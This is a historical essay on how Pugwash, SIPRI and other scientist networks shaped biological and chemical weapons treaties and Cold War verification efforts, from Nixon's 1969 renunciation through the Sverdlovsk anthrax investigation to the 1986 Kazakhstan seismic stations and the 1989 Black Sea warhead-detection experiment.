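*President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) defines biological weapons as living microorganisms that cause fatal or incapacitating disease in people, animals or plants. Toxins are nonliving poisons that some organisms make, so they fall between biological and chemical weapons. By the late 1960s both superpowers had advanced biological weapons. The US Army developed its weapons at Fort Detrick in Maryland and tested them at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah.

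An attacker using biological weapons would usually spray microbes as a fine mist for people to breathe in. A small amount could infect hundreds of square miles, but nobody could be sure where the mist would drift or how many people would fall ill, and symptoms might take days to appear. In October 1969 National Security Council staff wrote that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". They thought retaliation in kind would come too late to achieve anything, and that in an all-out nuclear war the weapons would probably be redundant.

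The microbes also died in storage. *The Problem of Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1975), a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), quotes an estimate that most agents have half-lives of three to six months even under refrigeration. With a half-life of four months, only an eighth of a stock would survive a year. An army that wanted a usable stockpile would have to keep producing more, and inspectors could look for that production.

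In *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, Jonathan Tucker notes that secret American field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a mass scale. He finds it plausible that officials feared poorer countries would acquire them as a cheap substitute for nuclear bombs, and that Nixon hoped to persuade those countries that they were not worth having. Biological weapons added little to the power of the United States because it already had thousands of nuclear warheads, but other countries lacked that reason to do without them.

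### From the 1959 conference to the study group

Pugwash took up the issue of biological weapons because China and North Korea had accused United Nations forces of germ warfare in the Korean War, and no international body was equipped to investigate. Julian Perry Robinson, a British chemist who joined the work in the late 1960s, gives this account in *Contribution of the Pugwash movement to the international regime* (1998).

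Twenty-six people met in Nova Scotia in August 1959 for a conference on chemical and biological warfare. Martin Kaplan, an American microbiologist at the World Health Organization, helped plan it and then led Pugwash's work in this field for decades. The participants thought inspection would be "incomparably more difficult" for these weapons than for nuclear ones. They recommended that every country join the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits using chemical and biological weapons in war. The United States had not ratified it. They also wanted governments to end secrecy in microbiology and toxicology.

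Mikhail Dubinin, a Soviet chemist with long experience of his country's chemical warfare preparations, disclosed at the meeting that about two milligrams of certain compounds on the skin could kill a person. These were the V agents, a new kind of nerve gas, and Western governments still classified even their chemical identity. The US Army did not publish its own estimates of the lethal dose for about another twenty years. Dubinin's disclosure did not prevent an arms race. The United States began large-scale production of a V agent in 1961, and the Soviet Union followed in 1972.

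Pugwash then did little about biological weapons for several years. In 1962 one of its working groups concluded that the procedures for eliminating nuclear weapons would also be adequate for biological ones, a conclusion Robinson found astonishing. He suspects that the biologists later wanted their own group partly so that physicists would not dominate the discussion.

The idea for that group came from conversations on the beach at Dubrovnik in 1963. Meselson had just visited the Paris headquarters of a Western European Union agency that inspected laboratories in the defence alliance's member countries for biological weapons work. He, Marcovich, Kaplan and three others proposed trying something similar with a few countries from eastern, western and non-aligned Europe. The following year the Karlovy Vary conference set up the Pugwash study group to carry out the proposal.

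At its 1965 meeting in Trieste, the group judged that biological weapons were not yet developed enough for more than limited military use, according to its report to Pugwash. That October it decided to leave chemical weapons aside because armies were already too attached to them for a quick agreement. It saw a better chance of banning biological weapons before they improved.

### Trial inspections

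The group's first experiment covered four laboratories, in Stockholm, Copenhagen, Vienna and Prague. Pugwash could not afford much more. The Swedish government was then planning a peace research institute and had asked Pugwash, among others, for advice. That institute, SIPRI, opened in 1966 with money from the Swedish parliament and took over the inspections. Joseph Rotblat was one of the experiment's three scientific consultants and also served as an inspector.

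SIPRI approached 22 laboratories and factories in nine European countries, and 14 agreed to take part, including sites in NATO, Warsaw Pact and neutral countries. In 1968 and early 1969, small teams visited each site, usually for a day or two, to find out whether it could secretly produce 10 kilograms of microbial paste, enough to attack a few square kilometres. Before touring the site, the teams went through a questionnaire with the director about staff, equipment, the quantities of microbes produced and employees' vaccinations.

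The inspections took place under easy conditions. None of the sites was secret, SIPRI had chosen several because it had friends there, and the directors knew the inspectors' names weeks in advance. No American or Soviet laboratory took part. SIPRI could not test whether its inspectors would detect cheating, because equipping a mock weapons plant would have cost about $100,000, nine times what it spent on the whole project.

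The study asked scientists connected with the project to guess how likely an inspection team would be to discover secret production at a laboratory. They had to imagine that the team had already inspected the laboratory five times, had good access to its records and then arrived unannounced while production was under way. Fifty-one people gave a figure. On average, those involved in the experiment put the chance of discovery at about one in two, while people who had not taken part in the visits gave answers about 20 per cent lower.

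If every visit had an independent one-in-two chance of success, three visits would expose a violator seven times out of eight. The real chance would be lower, because inspectors who miss false records once will probably miss them again. However, an army would need far more than 10 kilograms, and a larger amount would be harder to hide. SIPRI cautiously concluded that substantial verification was possible if inspectors had documents and free access to buildings and staff, and could either visit at short notice or stay permanently.

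This finding was more hopeful than the one the participants had reached in 1959, and it came from practical experience. Governments made little use of it. By February 1971, when Pugwash held a symposium in Geneva on rapid detection of microbes, the negotiators there were already deciding to do without serious verification.

### Nixon's review

The American review began with Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, who told Kissinger on 30 April 1969 that he was increasingly concerned about the chemical and biological programmes and wanted the National Security Council to consider them at once. Kissinger (1969) ordered the study in *National Security Study Memorandum 59*, after advising Nixon that public concern was growing.

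The public was concerned mainly because thousands of sheep had died near Dugway after an Army test in March 1968, and because American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), the government review's report, traced the controversy to testing and transport accidents, the war, and new arms control proposals. The sheep deaths and the Vietnam operations both involved chemicals, so they help to explain why the government reviewed its policy, but not why it gave up biological weapons and kept chemical ones. Biological weapons were probably easier to give up, since nobody was using them in Vietnam.

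The military and civilian sides of the Pentagon disagreed. Defence Secretary Laird's office recommended keeping only defensive research, and every other agency agreed except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. Document summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* show that the Pentagon delivered its contribution late and that Laird insisted on seeing the main papers as his department drafted them. That summer he told his staff to stop using the term "CBW" because it lumped together two separate programmes. The first item in Nixon's decision, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), abolished the term, an unusually clear link between an adviser's argument and a president's order.

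Scientists inside the government also contributed to the review. The President's Science Advisory Committee submitted information and proposals. The White House science office was represented when a committee of senior officials discussed the options on 30 October, according to minutes from the Nixon Library (2019). These advisers had a formal role and did not need Pugwash to reach the president.

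### What Meselson contributed

Meselson first studied biological weapons in the summer of 1963, when he worked for the American disarmament agency at Paul Doty's suggestion. Robinson writes that Kissinger first encountered serious thinking about controlling them in May 1967, at a Pugwash workshop on European security in Mariánské Lázně, Czechoslovakia, where Meselson introduced him to the subject. But the two men were Harvard colleagues and could have had the same conversation at Harvard. They resumed contact in 1969 when they ran into each other at an airport, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012).

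On 25 July 1969 Doty and Meselson chaired a meeting near Harvard with 29 participants, all based in the United States. One was Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff, who later prepared Kissinger's briefing on the agencies' positions. James Russell Wiggins, a former ambassador to the United Nations, suggested that the United States renounce biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The group judged that these weapons added nothing to the nuclear deterrent. A month later Slater, the president of the Salk Institute, sent Kissinger a summary (Slater 1969), and Kissinger replied that his officials would consider the suggestions.

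The government's own analysis that October used much the same reasoning as the scientists, and Guhin's attendance is one way that reasoning could have reached the White House. But officials may not have needed to hear it from outside, since several agencies had their own experts and the military objections to the weapons were fairly obvious.

Meselson telephoned Kissinger on the evening of the announcement and asked if his paper had been useful. According to the White House note of the call, Kissinger said it had, because "it showed the outside and inside communities working together". He may have been being polite. Taken literally, his answer means that the paper gave political support to a policy, not that it changed Kissinger's mind. The National Security Archive points out that neither Kissinger nor Nixon mentioned the decision in his memoirs, so the memoirs don't settle the question.

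The case for Meselson's influence is stronger on toxins, which Nixon's announcement had not clearly covered. In January 1970 Meselson sent Kissinger a paper arguing that the United States would lose nothing important by treating toxins as biological weapons. Nixon renounced toxin weapons the following month. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview with Meselson, credits the decision to him alone in its introduction. The timing is consistent with his influence, but officials had been debating how to classify toxins before he wrote, so he probably does not deserve sole credit.

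In both cases American scientists advised their own government. Pugwash had given some of them practice in thinking about the subject and an early chance to talk to Kissinger, but no Soviet or other foreign scientist appears to have influenced the outcome.

### Britain's draft treaty

Foreign contacts mattered more in Britain. Robinson asks whether the convention would have come about without the meetings between Pugwash biologists and two policymakers, Kissinger and the British minister Fred Mulley. The question still appears, for instance in a Pugwash (2025) presentation. Robinson's question is rhetorical, and he worked for SIPRI, but he offers some evidence about Mulley.

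SIPRI told British ministers about the trial inspections and encouraged them to propose a separate treaty on biological weapons. On 12 July 1968 Mulley told the cabinet that progress on chemical weapons was difficult because the United States would not ratify the Geneva Protocol. Britain then proposed in Geneva to deal with biological weapons first and submitted a draft treaty the next year. Nixon supported the draft's aims in his November announcement. His officials had noted in October that he could do so only if he gave up everything but defensive research.

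SIPRI's influence was complicated because it later publicly opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, fearing that such a treaty would seem to condone the chemicals the United States was using in Vietnam. The idea of a separate treaty was also not unique to Pugwash. The American geneticist Joshua Lederberg had published a proposal for a treaty on germ warfare in the *Washington Post* in 1966.

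Until 1971, the Soviet Union objected to treating biological weapons separately from chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and provides for no inspections. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The United States could accept this because it thought the weapons useless and was giving them up whatever the Soviet Union did. Robinson writes that the two superpowers apparently accepted the lack of verification for quite different reasons.

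### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian drug and vaccine organisation whose institutes and factories worked on weapons. Biopreparat and the military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people. The West learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the violation in 1992.

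Leading scientists had helped persuade the government to do this. The most important was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who became a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences in 1974. He and his allies argued that genetic engineering could produce better weapons and that Soviet biology was dangerously behind the West. Military money would also help them rebuild a field that political interference had badly damaged under Stalin and Khrushchev.

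The Soviet biological weapons programme is the strongest evidence in the record against optimistic accounts of Pugwash. The Soviet Academy of Sciences ran the Soviet Pugwash group, and its leaders had the political access that made Mikhail Millionshchikov so valuable in the discussions of missile defence. Ovchinnikov used the same kind of access to promote weapons that his government had just promised to give up. The Pugwash biologists had also hoped to ban biological weapons before they improved, but genetic engineering gave Soviet scientists a new reason to expect better ones.

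Pugwash had never discussed these weapons with Soviet scientists as intensively as SADS discussed missile defence. No Soviet scientist sat on the biological group's steering committee, and SIPRI's inspectors visited no Soviet laboratory. The failure may therefore reflect a shortage of dialogue as well as the limits of what dialogue could achieve.

Inspections might also have reduced Soviet suspicion of the United States. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were still secretly making biological weapons. The treaty gave them no way to find out that they were wrong.

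### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. People can catch anthrax by eating infected meat or by breathing in spores of the bacterium. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat.

Meselson thought the Soviet explanation was plausible. He discussed it with health officials in Moscow in 1986, and in 1988 he helped bring Soviet doctors to the United States to present their evidence. According to Pugwash's history on the Nobel Prize website, Pugwash contacts helped him become the first American expert to gain access to medical records of the outbreak. In the 1980s, however, he depended on evidence that Soviet officials had selected.

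Matthew Meselson got much better evidence about the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1992 he took a team to the city that included the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin, who interviewed victims' families. The KGB had confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept notes and tissue samples, which showed chest damage typical of inhaled anthrax.

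The team then mapped where the victims had been during the day. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running about four kilometres south from the military laboratory. Farther along the same line, sheep and cattle had died in villages up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April, shortly before people began to fall ill. Bad meat was very unlikely to have produced a pattern that followed the wind. Meselson, Guillemin and their colleagues concluded in *Science* in 1994 that spores had escaped from the laboratory.

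In the study, a scientist disproved an account he had once found credible, but it came fifteen years after the outbreak. In the meantime, his reputation had made the false account more believable in the West. His contacts with Soviet colleagues got him a hearing in Moscow, but to establish what had happened, he needed free access to the city where the outbreak occurred and witnesses who were no longer afraid to talk.

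### The chemical weapons workshops

Pugwash revived its study group in 1974 to work on a treaty against chemical weapons, this time with a Soviet chemist, Oleg Reutov, on the steering committee. By 1992 the group had held 25 meetings with 312 people from 38 countries. It kept meeting when governments could not agree. In March 1982 it met in Geneva while American-Soviet talks were stalled, largely because of American allegations of chemical attacks in Afghanistan and Kampuchea, as the Pugwash newsletter reported.

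The main technical problem was that ordinary factories use many of the same ingredients as weapons plants, so inspectors would have to visit private companies, which worried about their trade secrets. The group therefore arranged trial visits to chemical plants in West Germany in 1977, the United States in 1978, Sweden in 1979 and Switzerland in 1982. A visit to East Germany, originally planned for 1980, took place in 1987. It was the first time Western chemical weapons specialists had seen a production complex in the Soviet bloc. Governments later carried out their own trial inspections, and Pugwash helped them compare the results.

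This work was much closer to the negotiations than the biological study group had been. By the time governments agreed on the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, their negotiators outnumbered the other participants at the workshops. Unlike the 1972 convention, the treaty has an international agency that inspects for violations. Robinson finds it hard to imagine that so much contact had no influence. That is reasonable but proves little, because Iraq's use of mustard gas against Iran had also given governments an urgent reason to act, and the end of the Cold War made agreement easier. He is more persuasive about industry, which he thinks might have joined the negotiations without Pugwash, but probably more slowly and with more friction.

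Robinson's most specific claim is that a Pugwash and SIPRI study of thiodiglycol affected the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals. Textile manufacturers use thiodiglycol as a solvent, and Iraq had bought it to make mustard gas. The two organizations looked at how much of it the world normally produced and consumed, to find out whether inspectors could notice a diversion to weapons. Historians could check Robinson's claim by comparing drafts from before and after the two meetings on thiodiglycol in Geneva in 1990.

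## What joint field measurements achieved in the Gorbachev years

Pugwash's chemical weapons specialists had been visiting factories since 1977, but American and Soviet nuclear scientists still did little together except talk. That changed in July 1986, when American seismologists set up instruments around the main Soviet nuclear test site, in Kazakhstan. Three years later, American physicists put a radiation detector on a Soviet cruiser, directly above a live nuclear warhead. American officials had argued that nobody could verify the agreements Moscow was proposing, and the scientists hoped to prove them wrong.

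Other scientists can check the published measurements from both projects, but the evidence about the projects' political effects is weaker. Most of it comes from the American physicists Frank von Hippel and Thomas Cochran and the Soviet physicist Roald Sagdeev, who recounted the story together in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (2026). They took part in the work and are naturally proud of it.

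### Three committees

Around 1980 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences stopped supporting SADS. The physicist Richard Garwin said in Peace Magazine that its direct successor was the US National Academy of Sciences' Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC), which Paul Doty helped to found. From June 1981 CISAC met regularly with a matching group from the Soviet Academy.

In early 1983 the two groups discussed banning weapons that attack satellites. That August Moscow announced that it would stop testing such weapons and submitted a draft treaty to the United Nations. Von Hippel wrote in 1989 that the draft drew a good deal on a model treaty by Garwin and Kurt Gottfried, a Cornell physicist. Historians could test this by comparing the two texts.

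The second group began as a response to President Reagan's announcement of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) on 23 March 1983. That spring Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy, founded the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. It published an open letter asking American scientists whether they still opposed missile defence, as they had told Soviet colleagues they did in the 1960s. Only the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which veterans of the wartime bomb project had founded in 1945, replied directly. It still opposed missile defence, and it sent a delegation to Moscow that November.

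CISAC existed partly to advise the US government, while the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) was free to start its own projects. Von Hippel was chairman of the FAS, which had a few thousand members. In *Citizen Scientist*, an interview by Kurokawa (2019), he guessed that the Soviets liked his title because it made him sound like the chairman of all American scientists.

Velikhov ran the Soviet fusion programme and was an expert on high-powered lasers. He held posts that had belonged to Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, the two scientists who had come to support limits on missile defence. In December 1984 the party's Central Committee sent him to Britain with Mikhail Gorbachev, and he soon became a close adviser. Von Hippel says that the Americans had never heard of Gorbachev and could only hope that the scientists they met were influential, so their access to the next Soviet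 leader was largely luck.

### The Soviet testing moratorium

Gorbachev became leader in March 1985. On 30 July he announced that Soviet nuclear tests would stop on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year, or longer if the United States joined it. By then both countries tested only underground, where a 1974 treaty limited explosions to 150 kilotons, as the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* notes.

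The Reagan administration refused to join Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests. Its officials said that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests, that the United States needed to test warheads for new missiles, and that Moscow might be cheating with small explosions. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times, until February 1987. The public response was much weaker than it had been to the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, perhaps because moving tests underground had nearly ended the fallout that had frightened people.

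### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

In October 1985, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov suggested to von Hippel that an outside group might check that the Soviets had stopped nuclear testing. Cochran, who worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, had a similar idea. He wrote to Reagan and Gorbachev in early 1986, but the Soviet foreign ministry rejected his proposal. The FAS advised him to try the Soviet Academy instead.

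Three groups presented plans at a workshop in Moscow in May 1986. An international association of parliamentarians could monitor the moratorium only if the United States also stopped testing. A seismologist from the US Geological Survey needed his government's support, which he was unlikely to get. The NRDC could proceed without a US moratorium or government support, and within days it signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy for stations around the main test sites of both countries. It quickly raised $1 million from American foundations. A team of American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan on 9 July, and the expedition brought roughly twenty tons of equipment.

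Velikhov later told von Hippel that hardliners in the Politburo objected strongly to the foreigners. When Gorbachev suggested calling the project off, Velikhov says he replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." The story depends on Velikhov's word, and it is hard to reconcile with the joint account of 2026, in which he spent a weekend seeking government approval before he signed. He may have had some officials' consent but not the Politburo's. Either way, admitting the foreigners was a much larger concession than the unmanned "black boxes" Khrushchev had offered in 1962.

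The three stations stood on granite about 200 kilometres from the test site. The American geologist William Leith found that this granite was very similar to that of Degelen mountain, where the Soviets tested bombs. In *Geology of NRDC Seismic Station Sites in Eastern Kazakhstan, USSR* (Leith 1987), he suggested that recordings of American tests at these stations could help seismologists interpret Soviet tests recorded in the United States. Before the stations opened, according to a research grant summary on Grantome, the nearest stations supplying data were in Iran, Afghanistan and India, and the seismic waves crossed geologically active regions on the way.

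The seismologists chose instruments that could record rapid vibrations. Von Hippel explained the reason to Gorbachev that July with a recording made in Norway in 1979. At one to three vibrations per second, an earthquake near Alaska hid a half-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan. At three to five per second, the earthquake was much weaker and the explosion stood out clearly. (Von Hippel has described it both as a chemical blast and as a nuclear test, but the method works for either.) Rapid vibrations fade with distance, so stations inside the country can use more of them.

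Because the Soviets had stopped testing, the first recordings from Kazakhstan showed only earthquakes. In 1987 the teams buried and set off chemical explosive charges of 10, 20 and 10 tons. *High-frequency seismic observation in Eastern Kazakhstan, USSR* reports the signals recorded 156 to 637 kilometres away. At its clearest, the signal was 400 times as strong as the background noise. At 50 vibrations per second, it was still twice as strong as the noise about 250 kilometres away.

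Opponents of a test ban claimed that exploding a bomb in a huge cavern could weaken its signal 300-fold, a figure von Hippel and colleagues consider exaggerated. Even with that reduction, a 3-kiloton test would look roughly like 10 tons (0.01 kilotons) of explosive, which the three stations around one Soviet test site could detect. Detecting an explosion would not show whether it was nuclear, however, since mines also use explosives. The stations could also provide little information about the rest of the Soviet Union.

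The seismologists repeated the experiment in Nevada in 1988. The ground there was about as quiet as in Kazakhstan, but the signals from the explosions were much weaker. Anyone who judged from Nevada alone would have underestimated how easy the Soviet site was to monitor.

### What Congress did with the recordings

Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman, held up the first recording from Kazakhstan in the House of Representatives. In August 1986 the House passed a measure to stop American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviets also refrained. Cochran recalls that he and his colleagues briefed a few moderate Democrats who had not yet supported a moratorium, and that this changed their minds. Historians could check this against the members' earlier votes and statements.

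Ed Nawrocki, a Pentagon aide who opposed the project and had no reason to flatter the scientists, gives better evidence of its effect. He said the administration had made verification its main public objection to a test ban because it was such a "showstopper", and had said little about its other reasons. The NRDC was therefore "out to undermine" the government's best argument.

Winning that argument did not stop the tests. The Senate did not follow the House, the Soviets resumed testing in February 1987, and the United States kept testing until September 1992. The law that ended American testing passed the following month, six years after the House vote and after the Soviet Union had dissolved. It also required the government to negotiate a complete ban. Countries signed one in 1996, but it has not entered into force. The recordings had made one objection to a ban harder to defend, but the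 end of the Cold War probably did more to overcome the others.

Von Hippel argued in 1989 that the stations had a wider effect by showing, before the two governments concluded the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987, that Moscow would accept foreign monitoring on its territory. He had the order of events right, but he cited no negotiator who said the stations had mattered.

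### A cheap answer to missile defence

Velikhov's committee advised Gorbachev not to copy SDI. In 1983 Velikhov led a critical review of Soviet plans for laser defences, and the following year Sagdeev and the military analyst Andrei Kokoshin led a study recommending an "asymmetric response". Countermeasures such as decoys would cost far less than the defence, as the Americans had argued about ABMs in the 1960s. The orbiting laser stations proposed for SDI would also be large and vulnerable. According to *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel 2013), Garwin had taught the Soviet scientists much of this.

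In September 1985 Gorbachev told Time magazine that missile defence was "sheer fantasy", and over the next two years his government closed most of its own similar programmes. This is a well-documented case of scientific influence, because the studies came before the decision and the scientists who wrote them had access to Gorbachev. However, it was mainly a case of Soviet experts influencing their own government. The country was short of money and already had a reason to prefer the cheap option, and the scientists could assure Gorbachev that it would work.

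They also advised against letting SDI continue to block treaties. Arms control was at an impasse when Andrei Sakharov returned to Moscow from internal exile in December 1986 (von Hippel 2017). Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons only if the United States limited its work on missile defence. The Reykjavik summit had failed that October because Reagan refused this condition.

Jeremy Stone, head of the FAS, had been arguing against the Soviet position since at least April 1985. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista 2023) quotes a statement in which he told the Soviets that Americans would lose interest in SDI once both sides were disarming. On 11 February 1987, Stone and von Hippel visited Sakharov at home. Stone repeated that Moscow should ignore SDI and agree to cuts, and Sakharov replied that he planned to say the same at a scientists' forum three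 days later, which he did.

The KGB had bugged the flat, and the KGB chairman sent Gorbachev a partial transcript of the conversation. Scholars gained access to it after the Soviet Union collapsed. That same month another adviser, Alexander Yakovlev, urged Gorbachev in a memorandum to separate the two issues. Gorbachev soon did so, and in December he and Reagan signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated 2,611 missiles.

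Historians can rarely show that a foreign scientist's argument reached a leader in the month he changed his policy. Even here, the transcript does not show that the argument persuaded him. Someone, presumably Gorbachev, underlined passages in it, mostly facts about the two sides' forces. Sakharov had made up his mind before his visitors arrived, and Yakovlev was giving the same advice. SDI had also become less frightening, because Congress had confined it to research and development.

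### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In 1987 Velikhov used a visit to the seismic stations to open another secret site. Cochran had brought three members of the House, some of their staff and several journalists. One evening in Moscow, Velikhov called to say they would all fly to Siberia at midnight.

Visitors went to see a huge unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside the Soviet Union, where the ABM Treaty did not allow early-warning radars. American officials also said that it could direct interceptors in battle. The visitors saw that the building could not withstand a nearby nuclear explosion. They also measured the spacing of the radar's receivers, which depends on its wavelength. The spacing was wide, which meant that the wavelength was too long for guiding interceptors.

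The visit therefore undermined one American accusation and confirmed the other, because the radar was for early warning but was in a forbidden place. In 1988 the Soviet government offered to dismantle it, and in 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it broke the treaty. The visit may have hastened these steps, but Washington had already been complaining about the location. Sagdeev recalls that the Soviet defence industry first wanted Velikhov to present the radar to the world as an instrument for international science.

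### A warhead on the Black Sea

The second joint experiment grew out of a mistake. The Soviets wanted the planned Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) to limit nuclear cruise missiles on ships, but the Americans replied that nobody could tell a nuclear cruise missile from a conventional one. A Soviet institute director then told Velikhov that he could detect warheads from kilometres away by looking for radioactive argon that their neutrons would create in the air. Velikhov told Gorbachev before anyone had checked the claim, and in December 1987 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union could detect nuclear weapons on ships without boarding them.

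Sagdeev wanted to correct Gorbachev's error. His committee's paper for a February 1988 workshop in Florida found no technical basis for Gorbachev's statement. The episode clearly showed that Soviet scientists could contradict their leader in front of Americans. A joint study with the FAS, *Detecting nuclear warheads* (Fetter, Frolov and colleagues, 1990), concluded that detectors could find ordinary, unshielded warheads from tens of metres away.

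Cochran and Velikhov agreed to test this on a real warhead. Cochran (2011) writes in *The Black Sea Experiment* that Yuli Khariton, who directed a Soviet weapons laboratory, later told von Hippel that he had strenuously objected and Gorbachev had overruled him. On 5 July 1989 the cruiser *Slava* lay at anchor off Yalta with a nuclear-armed missile in one of its sixteen launch tubes and the other fifteen empty.

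Plutonium and uranium give off gamma rays with characteristic energies, so a detector that measures energy precisely can identify them. The Americans used a detector of this kind, made with a germanium crystal. The Soviets had allowed only ten minutes of measurement, with a KGB officer to enforce the limit, but the Americans added "setup" periods and collected 24 minutes of data. A Soviet team flew past in helicopters and counted neutrons from plutonium-240, an impurity in weapons plutonium. These two teams produced the most important results, while two large Soviet gamma-ray detectors failed.

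| Detector | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American germanium crystal | On the launch tube, about 70 cm from the warhead | Identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239 |
| Soviet neutron counters | Helicopter about 30 metres away | 6.9 counts a second above background, against a detection threshold of 2.5 |
| Soviet neutron counters | Helicopter about 76 metres away | 2.9 counts a second above background, against a threshold of 2.7 |
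| Soviet gamma-ray detector on a truck | Vessel passing alongside | Detected radioactivity in the ship's steel but not the warhead |
| Soviet gamma-ray telescope on a truck | On shore | Detected nothing |

The germanium detector counted 393 gamma rays a second above the warhead, 36 on the empty tube next to it and 11 on the open deck. In *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990) calculated that the detector could probably have identified the warhead from about four metres. An inspector would have to board a ship to get that close, and the US Navy was determined to keep Soviet inspectors off its ships.

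The helicopters took their measurements from much farther away, but the figures in *The Black Sea Experiment* by Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (1990) show that the more distant one barely detected the warhead. Both teams also knew which tube held the missile, and the tube stood above the deck with no shielding. A navy could cheat by putting a layer of tungsten around the warhead or keeping it ashore until a crisis. Cochran (1989), in *Black Sea Experiment Only a Start*, accepted this and proposed combining detectors with seals on the launchers and checks in port.

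The Soviet scientists revealed that they had used the same helicopter system in 1978 and 1979 to look for nuclear weapons on American ships in the Mediterranean, and they listed the ships and dates. Officials in Washington had worried that such measurements might reveal how a warhead worked. The American team thought that a few short readings would not. But Cochran later heard that weapons scientists at Livermore, working from a library of American designs, had inferred that the Soviet warhead was a two-stage weapon. Russian laboratories also disputed the American team's assurance.

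Governments made little direct use of the experiment. In September 1989, American and Soviet officials agreed to set the cruise missile question aside and finish the rest of START. In June 1990, the United States accepted a "politically binding" limit of 880 nuclear cruise missiles at sea for each side, with no inspections. Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026) describes the experiment as having shown that START could be verified. This is an overstatement, because the treaty contained no verified limit on these missiles.

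Later events suggest that verification had never been the main obstacle. The night before the experiment, the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov told the Americans that the Soviet Union might take its tactical warheads off surface ships if the United States did the same. Cochran passed this on to General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Powell rejected the idea in December 1989, partly because there was no effective way to verify it. In September 1991, as the Soviet Union was falling apart, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would remove such weapons from its ships anyway. Gorbachev made a similar pledge eight days later, and neither leader asked for verification.

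### Gorbachev's testimony and the rival explanations

Velikhov was one of the advisers Gorbachev named in his tribute to Pugwash scientists. But Velikhov's American contacts in the 1980s came mainly through CISAC, the FAS and fusion research. Pugwash contributed mostly indirectly, by giving an earlier generation of Soviet physicists the habit of discussing weapons with Americans. Velikhov inherited their posts and their interest in the subject.

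Gorbachev's words at the time were more modest. In the autumn of 1987 von Hippel and three West Europeans, who had met in a Pugwash working group in Austria, sent him a proposal for cutting conventional forces in Europe. He replied that it was "very close to our understanding of the problem". His reply showed agreement, but not who had persuaded whom. Von Hippel wrote two years later that somebody had invited the four of them to write, though by 2019 he could not remember who had suggested it. If the invitation came from Gorbachev's advisers, they were probably collecting foreign support for a policy they already favoured.

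Velikhov used foreign scientists to help Gorbachev politically at home. After von Hippel lectured Gorbachev on seismology in July 1986, *Pravda* reported the meeting on its front page. Von Hippel thinks the meeting was held for this publicity, because Gorbachev needed to show his domestic opponents that the world supported him.

Gorbachev's own convictions are the hardest rival explanation to rule out. Before the agreement with the NRDC, he had already announced the moratorium, within five months of taking power, and proposed in January 1986 to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000. A leader who already wants to end the arms race will choose advisers who agree with him. Velikhov might have helped to form those convictions on the trip to Britain or soon afterwards, but the Americans who later told Velikhov's story were not present.

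A second explanation is that American pressure, through Reagan's military spending and SDI, forced the Soviet Union towards bankruptcy and left Gorbachev no choice. Herbert Abrams called this a conservative myth in his Physics Today review of Evangelista's book. Pressure may well have affected the terms of the INF Treaty, in which Gorbachev accepted Reagan's own proposal to eliminate a whole class of missiles. But Gorbachev refused to compete with SDI, and American pressure cannot explain the stations in Kazakhstan, because the Reagan administration had not asked for the stations and did not want a test ban.

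Economic need is also only a partial explanation. Evangelista lists the cost of the arms race among the reasons for Soviet restraint, along with the memory of the Second World War. Cost helps to explain why Gorbachev wanted fewer weapons and chose a cheap answer to SDI, but not why he let foreigners measure a warhead, which saved no money. Von Hippel adds that the American campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals encouraged Gorbachev's circle, who had thought that the arms industry ran the United States and now saw a chance that the country would respond.

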